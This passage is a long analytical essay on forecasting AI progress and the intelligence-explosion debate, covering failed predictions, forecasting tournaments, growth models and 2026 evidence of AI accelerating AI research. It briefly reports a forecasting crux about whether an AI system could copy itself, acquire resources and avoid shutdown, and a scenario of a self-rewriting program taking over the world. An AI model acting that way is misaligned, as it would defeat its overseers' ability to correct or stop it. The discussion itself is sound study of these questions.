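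Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, also distinguish "grind", which is progress that needs only work and money, from insight, which needs a new idea. People predict grind fairly well. Release dates for video games, for example, are often too optimistic but seldom absurd. Insight is harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and mathematicians seldom tried to guess when someone would prove it. Forecasting human-level AI could be harder still, because nobody can state exactly which ideas are missing, if any are. People who predict AI from the growth of computing power assume that only grind remains, often without arguing for it, Armstrong and Sotala complain.

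### Dates that failed and dates still open

The table gives some well-known long-range predictions and how they stood in December 2026.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event | Date given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | "More probable than not" before the end of the century | Failed |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
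| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity | By 2021 | Failed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2001 | His own team's AI surpasses people | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Failed |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | About 2029 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Merger of people and computers | About 2045 | Open |

Good's miss is only weak evidence against his judgment, since someone who calls an event slightly more likely than not should be wrong nearly half the time. Vinge's prediction is harder to score. He opened his 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by predicting that we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", or by 2023. An admirer could say that the chips and methods of 2023 were those means and people only had to use more of them, while a critic could reply that nobody had built a superhuman machine by then. Both could be right,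 because Vinge didn't explain how anyone would recognise the means before they had produced the machine.

Yudkowsky based the date he gave in 1996 on the growth of computing speed. Chalmers notes that he later marked the article "obsolete" and no longer endorsed the date or the argument behind it. Yudkowsky now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier obsolete. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argues that the early work still matters because Yudkowsky was already making dramatic predictions with too much confidence. In 1999, for example, he guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". But he was about twenty then, and Garfinkel acknowledges that the examples are cherry-picked and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better.

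Garfinkel's more useful example is the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a few deep insights and very little computing power, whose program would rewrite itself and soon take over the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and what Hanson called content, which is roughly data. Neither foresaw today's neural networks, but developing them has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data. This counts against Yudkowsky's view of how superintelligence would arise, though not against the possibility that today's much larger systems will improve themselves.

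Counting failed dates is an unfair way to judge the two sides, because only dates that have passed can fail. A 1965 prediction that ultraintelligent machines would arrive in 2100 would still not count as a failure, however poor the reasoning behind it. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, partly because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. His forecast also remains open until 2040, and it looks less secure than when he made it.

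### Armstrong and Sotala's study, and the mistake in it

Because a few embarrassing predictions are easy to find, Armstrong and Sotala examined a larger set. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between the predicted dates were common. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. They concluded that the two groups' predictions were indistinguishable.

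That conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. One column did show which predictions relied on "expert authority" and which relied on something else, such as a model or a philosophical argument. An AI researcher who explained a prediction could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on a researcher's opinion could count as an expert. Kurzweil, Good and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were each in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong supplied a new comparison:

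| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, although some are tiny. But this doesn't show that AI researchers predict AI *better* than other people, since nearly all the predicted dates were still in the future. People who cite the 2012 paper as proof that experts know no more than anyone else are relying on a result its authors have abandoned.

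Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and suggested that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors. This similarity is weak evidence that the newer predictions are wrong, because if people always say "twenty years", the forecast that finally comes true will look the same as the ones that failed.

Their test of wishful thinking has held up better. According to the "Maes-Garreau law", named by the magazine editor Kevin Kelly, experts expect AI to arrive late in their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases. Only 12 of those forecasts (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

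AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a different test on a cleaned version of the same data, with duplicates removed and a few predictions added. The correlation between people's age and how long they expected to wait for AI was practically zero (−0.017). If people based their predictions on when they expected to die, older people would predict much shorter waits. Some individuals may still hope that the Singularity will save them, but that hope doesn't explain the general pattern of dates.

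Early AI researchers as a group may have been less optimistic than is commonly believed. In the cleaned data, all six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of doing so, the probability of all six would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6 per cent, so those six people probably were unusually optimistic. But in the 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 of his colleagues, and AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* concludes that they were not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys.

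The six optimists are better known because they published their predictions, and MIRI has pointed out that people who think AI is imminent are more likely to do so. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. A list of famous failed predictions is therefore good evidence about famous forecasters, but it exaggerates how wrong the whole field was.

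### The Persuasion Tournament

On short-range questions about AI, recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake. The best evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists failed to change each other's minds about the danger of extinction. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

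By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
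| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advance in language models was behind all four results, so each group made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. Multiplying each column would give the four results together a chance of about 3 in 100,000 for the superforecasters and about 2 in 1,000 for the experts, but multiplication is only valid for independent events. The superforecasters' mistake was larger, which is a reason to hesitate before preferring their long-range AI forecasts to the experts'.

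The experts' advantage did not extend to other subjects. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts' predictions were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected faster progress in general, and progress in AI happened to be fast. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

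Superforecasters and experts both easily beat educated members of the public, but the typical member of either group failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Those rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat extending the trend.

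The institute wanted to know whether the best short-range forecasters held particular views about long-range danger, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Neither a superforecaster who thinks extinction very unlikely nor a worried specialist can therefore cite these scores against the other.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

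People who follow AI closely have recently done better at predicting benchmark results. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted how far AI would get by the end of 2025. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, so they resembled AI safety researchers more than AI researchers in general.

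| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert baseline scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
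| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of these forecasts were easier than they look, because OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the score on FrontierMath to 24 per cent and on SWE-Bench Verified to 71.7 per cent, and the organisers updated the survey's reference figures while people were still answering. The forecasters overestimated public concern and one benchmark but underestimated revenue by nearly half, so enthusiasm alone doesn't explain their errors. An outdated starting figure explains some of the error on revenue. But even if they had started from the correct $6.4 billion and tripled it, as the bolder ones might have done, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

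LEAP's more mainstream panel was too cautious about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult programming test. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

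The jump was less dramatic than the percentages suggest. A reader pointed out below the article that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but three different problems between them, so the total solved by AI systems rose from three to five. The median expert was still badly wrong, having expected five for 2030, but a test with so few problems can't measure the size of the error precisely.

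### Scoring a forecast about the Riemann hypothesis

LEAP also asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81 per cent and another quarter gave 30 per cent or less. A proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was found with AI in November 2026, so the event they were forecasting happened well before 2040.

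A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For forecasts of 60, 81 and 30 per cent, the scores are

(1 − 0.60)² = 0.16, (1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.04 and (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49.

The most optimistic of the three did best, but somebody who gives 100 per cent to everything would have scored a perfect 0. Suppose the real chance was 60 per cent. Over many such questions, a person who always says 60 would average

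0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24,

and a person who always says 81 would average about 0.28, which is worse. A single question can't show whether the optimist understood AI better or was lucky.

If you had thought the forecaster who said 81 per cent and the one who said 30 per cent equally likely to have the right view, the proof should raise your probability that the optimist has it to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.30), or 73 per cent. That would be a fair reason to listen to the optimist a little more about AI and mathematics, but hardly enough to settle a dispute about the Singularity.

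The score also doesn't reflect how early the proof came. An expert who spread a 60 per cent chance evenly over the fifteen years from 2026 to 2040 would have given 2026 only a 4 per cent chance. If LEAP had asked about that year alone, she would have scored (1 − 0.04)² ≈ 0.92, and even the optimist would have done almost as badly. So the experts who looked good on the 2040 question may have been nearly as surprised by the date as everyone else, which supports Armstrong and Sotala's choice of example for an unpredictable insight.

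### What the errors on both sides are worth

Good and Yudkowsky predicted dates that were too early, while the superforecasters of 2022 and LEAP's experts of 2025 expected too little progress. These errors don't cancel out. They show that a clever person with a persuasive argument can be decades wrong about when superhuman machines will arrive, and that well-informed people can expect advances from existing methods years too late.

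The recent errors deserve more weight for questions about the next few years, because they concern existing systems and come from forecasts that were recorded in advance and scored. They suggest moving cautious forecasts of AI's abilities somewhat earlier. But they are a poor reason to believe any particular date for the Singularity, since Good and Yudkowsky could also cite real progress in computing.

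A forecaster can predict benchmark scores correctly without knowing what they mean for the rest of the world. For example, RE-Bench gives a model well-defined research problems with clear, quick feedback, while a real laboratory has millions of lines of code and many projects running at once. A system could beat human experts on the benchmark and still be unable to run the laboratory. Epoch AI notes that people who expect the same benchmark scores can disagree about how informative those scores are about HLMI. In its survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

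Superforecasters face the same problem when they judge whether AI will replace them. In early 2026 LEAP's median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of them didn't think this would mean much. The human score dates from 2024, many questions favour systems with quick access to data, and companies can keep entering new models until one scores well by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in saying this, but the objections are reasonable.

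An intelligence explosion adds a difficulty that better benchmarks wouldn't remove. Forecasters do well in most years by assuming that current trends will continue, and in the Persuasion Tournament a rule that did only that was as good as the experts. Good's explosion would be a sharp break in the trend. Suppose one forecaster gives it no chance each year and another gives it 10 per cent. In every year without an explosion, the first scores a perfect 0 and the second scores 0.01. If the explosion comes in the tenth year, the first forecaster's total jumps to 1, while the second's is

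9 × 0.01 + (1 − 0.10)² = 0.90.

The second forecaster was better over the full ten years, but anyone who checked the records during the first nine years would have preferred the first forecaster.

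## Finding out what the experts disagree about

Nine quiet years can't decide between two forecasters who differ about the tenth, but their reasons might. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 50 per cent chance and someone who gives it 5 per cent usually agree about most of the argument, and it is often possible to find the point where they part. This takes four steps:

1. Settle the words, so that both people are answering the same question.
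2. Go through the argument one premise at a time until they disagree.
3. Ask each of them what evidence about that premise would change their mind.
4. Find out whether that evidence has come in.

Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change somebody's position on the larger dispute.

How to resolve a disagreement depends on what kind it is. If two people mean different things by "explosion", they need a definition. If they disagree about a fact, such as how much AI speeds up research today, they need a measurement. If they agree on every measurement but disagree about which past process AI research resembles, they have different models of progress, and may have to wait several years for results that favour one of them. They may also disagree about the burden of proof, meaning what to believe while the evidence is weak.

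To apply this to the Singularity, it helps to divide the argument a little differently from Chalmers's three premises. An intelligence explosion that breaks human history in two requires that:

- AI can do AI research with little human help;
- extra AI researchers make the research much faster, and don't just queue for computing power;
- the speed-up outruns the growing difficulty of the research for many generations of machines;
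- the resulting machines soon transform the world outside the laboratory.

Whether those machines would have goals of their own, which divides Field's two clusters of researchers, is a further question.

### Settling the words

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions from 28 works written between 1965 and 2026. Most of the terms were coined once and never used again. Even the shared terms vary in meaning. Good describes an explosion in the intelligence of machines, whereas Nordhaus defines a singularity as economic growth of more than 20 per cent a year. The economy could grow that fast without superintelligence if companies built enough ordinary robots.

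"Slow takeoff" may be the most misleading of these terms. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used it in 2018 for a future in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. A reporter who hears that somebody "expects a slow takeoff" could easily mistake that person for a sceptic.

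"Recursive self-improvement" also has at least two meanings. Clark separates a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its successor by itself, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI makes its developers steadily more productive. An expert who says recursive self-improvement has begun may mean the prosaic version, and a colleague who denies it may mean the maximalist one, so the two may agree about everything that is happening in the laboratory.

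The philosophers' dispute is also partly about words. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) attacks the strong claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for this. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most advocates have therefore imagined hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and intelligence approaches infinity at a definite date.

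The forum post *rebooting the singularity* introduces a reply by Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and a co-author. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from the strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend but nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar position. It concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that AI that improves AI could credibly change what models can do, within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

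In an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad complained that people were using the word "weak" to back away from what they had said. He called the weak version "an entirely different claim that needs an entirely different discussion". For the original meaning, he pointed to the volume by Eden and colleagues, whose editors said a singularity required accelerating growth and a break in history.

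Thorstad is right about the history of the term, but the weak claim may still be the one that matters. If AI compressed five years of progress into one and progress then slowed, Thorstad's singularity hypothesis would be false, but a government that had relied on its being false would have four fewer years to prepare than it expected. Thorstad and *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* don't disagree about the extreme explosion.

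### Thorstad's case against fast growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He disagrees with believers in the singularity about what happens next, mainly because he thinks research gets harder over time. He compares it to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are shrewder and deeper down. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad adds that machines would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the researchers.

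His next objection is that a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If AI could do nine-tenths of the work of research instantly but couldn't speed up the remaining tenth, research would go only ten times as fast. The slow tenth could plausibly include mining materials, building chip factories and generating electricity. Physical limits could also stop hardware from improving, since the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

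Thorstad also argues that better hardware increases intelligence surprisingly little. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but hardly anyone would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly.

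The positive arguments for an intelligence explosion are surprisingly thin. Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person to show that more intelligent designers build proportionately better machines. He suggested that a small difference in ability made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. The comparison also conflates intelligence with skill at designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was but designed no computers.

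Bostrom offered a formula, in which

rate of improvement = design effort / recalcitrance,

and recalcitrance means the effort that each further gain requires. Bostrom's route to hyperbolic growth assumes that recalcitrance falls as machines improve. He based this on the history of computing, supposing that systems had doubled in power every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. In fact, as Thorstad points out, the research effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. This part of the dispute is about a fact, and Thorstad wins it. But refuting Bostrom's reason for expecting an explosion doesn't show that there won't be one.

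### Rising difficulty against faster research

Most of Thorstad's opponents accept that research gets harder. They argue that progress can still accelerate if each gain in capability speeds up the next one more than rising difficulty slows it down.

Suppose that AI does all the research, that the first doubling of its capability takes 12 months, and that each doubling lets it work twice as fast. If every doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, it takes 1.5/2 = 0.75 times as long, and the doublings take

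12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 … months.

If every doubling requires three times as much work, it takes 3/2 = 1.5 times as long, and they take

12, 18, 27, 40.5, 60.8 … months.

Research gets harder in both series, but one is an explosion and the other fizzles out. So a sceptic has to show that the difficulty of finding ideas is growing faster than the researchers' ability, not just that it is growing.

Thorstad's figure for chips can support either side. Research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years, while chips went through about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more effort than the one before. The number of human researchers didn't double every two years, so they struggled to keep up. But if twice the hardware could do twice the research, each doubling would give AI far more than the extra 15 per cent needed for the next.

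Whether twice the hardware could do twice the research is therefore a crux. Thorstad's evidence suggests that it won't make a machine twice as intelligent. His opponents answer that it can run twice as many copies of the machine, which is a different way to get more research done. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), another Forethought paper, sets out a standard model of this. Call the efficiency with which AI turns computing power into research A, and hold the amount of computing power fixed. Then A grows at a rate proportional to

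A^(1 + λ − β),

where λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help and β (beta) how quickly ideas get harder to find. When the number of researchers doubles, research goes 2^λ times as fast, and each time A doubles, the next doubling takes 2^β times as much work. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. As the paper notes, this model describes an explosion of labour. The machines become more numerous, and not necessarily more intelligent.

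A reader of *rebooting the singularity* disputed the assumption that copies of a researcher are as good as new colleagues, arguing that each new colleague brings different ideas and training. One of the paper's authors replied that copies of a talented researcher, Ava, could retrain and have new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker and weaker engineers. The reader answered that a few copies would be useful, but that a company made up only of Avas would be a "groupthink factory" where everyone had the same blind spots.

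The forecast could reverse if copies are less useful than colleagues because they duplicate each other's work. If this duplication reduced λ from 1 to 0.5, doubling the number of copies would make research only 1.41 times as fast. The series that began 12, 9, 6.8 would instead begin 12, 12.7, 13.5, even though ideas got harder to find at the same rate. Researchers could learn something about this now by giving the same research programme to ten copies of a model and then to a hundred, and comparing what they achieve.

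Existing estimates don't settle the matter. The draft of Davidson's paper cited one for linear programming, a method of finding the best way to use limited resources. The same reader noticed that the draft gave the bottom of the 90 per cent range for the ratio λ/β as 0.082 instead of the source's 0.82, and the author agreed. The corrected range, 0.82 to 2.42, is mostly above 1, so the estimate favours acceleration, but it also includes values below 1 and is therefore compatible with either series.

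The explosion also doesn't have to reach infinity, so a critic who proves that it can't has ruled out very little of what worries people. If the accelerating series continued without limit, it would fit infinitely many doublings into four years, as in Chalmers's example. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this can't happen unless the time needed to produce each generation shrinks towards zero. If building and testing a new system always took at least three months, the doublings would stop getting faster after the sixth, but capability would still grow sixteenfold a year until something else limited it.

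### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the lessons of history

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky is an early example of two people who agreed about more than their audience may have noticed. Hanson accepted that change could be dramatic. In an article from the same year, which Cunningham quotes, he predicted that the world economy, which then doubled about every fifteen years, might come to double every week to every month. But he denied that one project could get so far ahead of all the others that it took control of the world.

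Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this because they disagreed about method. Hanson wanted to reason from patterns that had held in earlier transitions, such as the arrival of farming and of industry, when new ways of growing spread among many competitors. Yudkowsky thought these transitions were poor guides because none of them had involved redesigning the intelligence that produced it. He preferred to reason from the mechanism of self-improvement. Each could have accepted all the other's historical facts without changing his mind, so more of them didn't help.

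They debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026), the firm announced that it would return to the question in October 2026 with four new speakers. The dispute in 2008 was about a small team with a brilliant program, but by 2026 it had narrowed mostly to how far large companies could get by improving their software without adding computing power.

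Fisher and Severini trace most disputes about whether AI will transform society to similar differences over history. They divide the participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Vinge was a strong transformationalist. In 1983 he held that the process leading to the Singularity "cannot yet be predicted", but that this didn't matter because the outcome was more certain than the process. Bostrom is a weak one, since he thinks the outcome depends on whether present trends continue and whether superintelligence is feasible. Fisher and Severini rightly say that the strong position needs a great deal of argument to support it.

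Thorstad and Kurzweil draw opposite conclusions from growth that speeds up and then flattens. Thorstad points to world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model projected it would reach infinity by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and population may level off at around 11 billion. Kurzweil agrees that any single technology follows an S-curve and flattens, but he thinks a new technology always replaces it, so technology as a whole keeps advancing faster. They therefore agree that today's methods will reach their limits, but disagree about whether better ones will arrive in time to keep progress accelerating.

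A person's view of history also determines where they place the burden of proof. Thorstad holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that an intelligence explosion deserves a low probability until somebody provides it. David Roodman, whose 2020 model Cunningham also quotes, found that the long record of world output fits a curve that accelerates towards infinity. Roodman didn't expect output to become infinite, but thought that if the patterns of history continued, some sort of economic explosion would happen again. Someone who accepts this model would think that the end of acceleration needs explaining.

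The best way to deal with a dispute about the burden of proof is to ask both sides how likely they think an intelligence explosion is. Someone who calls it "unproven" and someone who says we should "take it seriously" may both put the chance at 10 per cent. If they do, they disagree about how to treat a 10 per cent chance, and no discovery about AI will resolve that disagreement.

Fisher and Severini's argument works well for Kurzweil, whose law of progress goes back to the Big Bang. It works less well for λ and β. People now guess their values from history because there are few measurements, but a laboratory that let AI do its research could measure them directly.

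### Two attempts to find the cruxes

In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the cruxes of the dispute about AI risk. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, argued with one another and proposed questions whose answers would be known by 2030. They then estimated how each possible answer would change their probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

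Their views hardly converged. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would show that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even knowing the answer would have closed only a small part of the gap between the two groups.

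The institute found little sign that the disagreement came from misunderstanding or lack of effort. The two sides expected fairly similar things to happen before 2030. They differed mainly about the longer run and about how the world works, as Fisher and Severini would predict. Much of the gap was about how fast things would happen. When the institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group's median estimate was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent.

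The gap was also hard to close for an arithmetical reason. Someone who starts with a very low probability can respond to strong evidence and still appear to have ignored it. Suppose a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent sees evidence that makes the odds ten times higher. The sceptic moves to about 1 per cent, which is still 19 points below someone at 20 per cent.

The institute and METR ran a smaller pilot in 2025 that asked about acceleration itself. The participants were 8 experts, all with some experience of forecasting AI, and 10 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be three times as fast. METR measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better methods as extra computing power, so a model that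 uses twice the computing power and methods twice as efficient is four times ahead.

The experts' median was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8. METR then asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5 per cent, but the superforecasters' rose to 18. So a large part of their disagreement was about whether AI would be able to do such research, a technical question that people can test. They would have learned much less from high scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many participants already expected those by 2027.

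Both groups thought a threefold acceleration by 2029 was unlikely, even with AI that could do a month's research better than people. Their doubt was evidently about bottlenecks and rising difficulty, so better AI researchers alone would not remove it.

The two groups disagreed much more about what would happen outside the laboratory. METR asked how likely four extreme events were, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18 per cent, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5 per cent. The gap didn't close when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were divided about that, so the groups disagreed partly about what such an acceleration would mean. The superforecasters also expected physical obstacles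 and human intervention to slow everything down. There were only 18 participants, so the exact medians are unreliable, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Which premises the evidence of 2026 bears on

By the autumn of 2026 there was direct evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and METR tentatively attributed most of the speedup to AI.

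This bears mainly on whether AI researchers make research faster or just wait for computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is evidence against the view that the process would stall at once. But the estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

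The finding probably gives Thorstad little reason to change his mind. He grants that research often speeds up in its early stages, and denies only that it will keep doing so through many rounds of self-improvement, so one doubling of pace is compatible with his view. To persuade him, somebody would have to show that equal gains kept arriving at shorter and shorter intervals over several generations of models, without a matching increase in staff or computing power.

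Patel changed his mind in November 2026 about when superintelligence will arrive. Earlier that year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's success in mathematics impressed him most. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February.

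Patel judges whether AI can do AI research by comparing it to mathematics. Machines excel at mathematics because a proof is right or wrong, and he thinks AI research is similar, since a new method either makes a model better at predicting text or doesn't. He considers AI research the more promising field for AI, because mathematicians value new concepts, which AI has rarely produced, while an AI company will accept any method that works.

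His readers objected that devising the measures is the hard part. One of them, Cindy Wu, argues in Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into scores that a machine can't cheat. Patel replies that some good general measures already exist, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. He also paid for a study of models' training since 2019, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data improved mainly through filtering and artificial examples, which AI researchers can produce without expert knowledge of other fields.

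This is a reasonable answer to Wu, but it doesn't give us λ or β. Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6. Mathematics can't show that this will happen, because a proof needs little besides thought, whereas a new training method needs a large experiment. His change of mind is good evidence that an informed person can find the recent results persuasive. It is stronger evidence about when AI will do the research than about how much that research will then improve AI.

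*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Erdil began by naming their crux, the "software-only singularity", in which AI makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months by using a fixed stock of computing power much better. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening within three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

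Thorstad's point about bottlenecks shows how demanding this is. Ten years of progress in six months is a twentyfold acceleration, so AI must speed up at least 95 per cent of the work, because anything it can't speed up will still take its usual time. Erdil and Kokotajlo could each say which part of the work they think will stay slow and how large it is, and a company that has automated most of its research could then check their answers.

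They are closer together than their dates suggest. Erdil puts the chance of a software-only singularity at 20 per cent. Evidence four times as likely if it is coming as if it isn't would raise that to 50 per cent. They agreed that the difference in probability isn't huge, and that the world needs a plan in either case.

Some of that evidence could arrive soon. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. If they do, and progress barely speeds up, Kokotajlo will have been right about what AI can do but wrong about its effects. If progress speeds up enormously while computing power hardly grows, Erdil will have to change position substantially. It may be hard to tell which has happened. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI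 research are getting harder to measure.

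## Reaching a judgement when experts disagree

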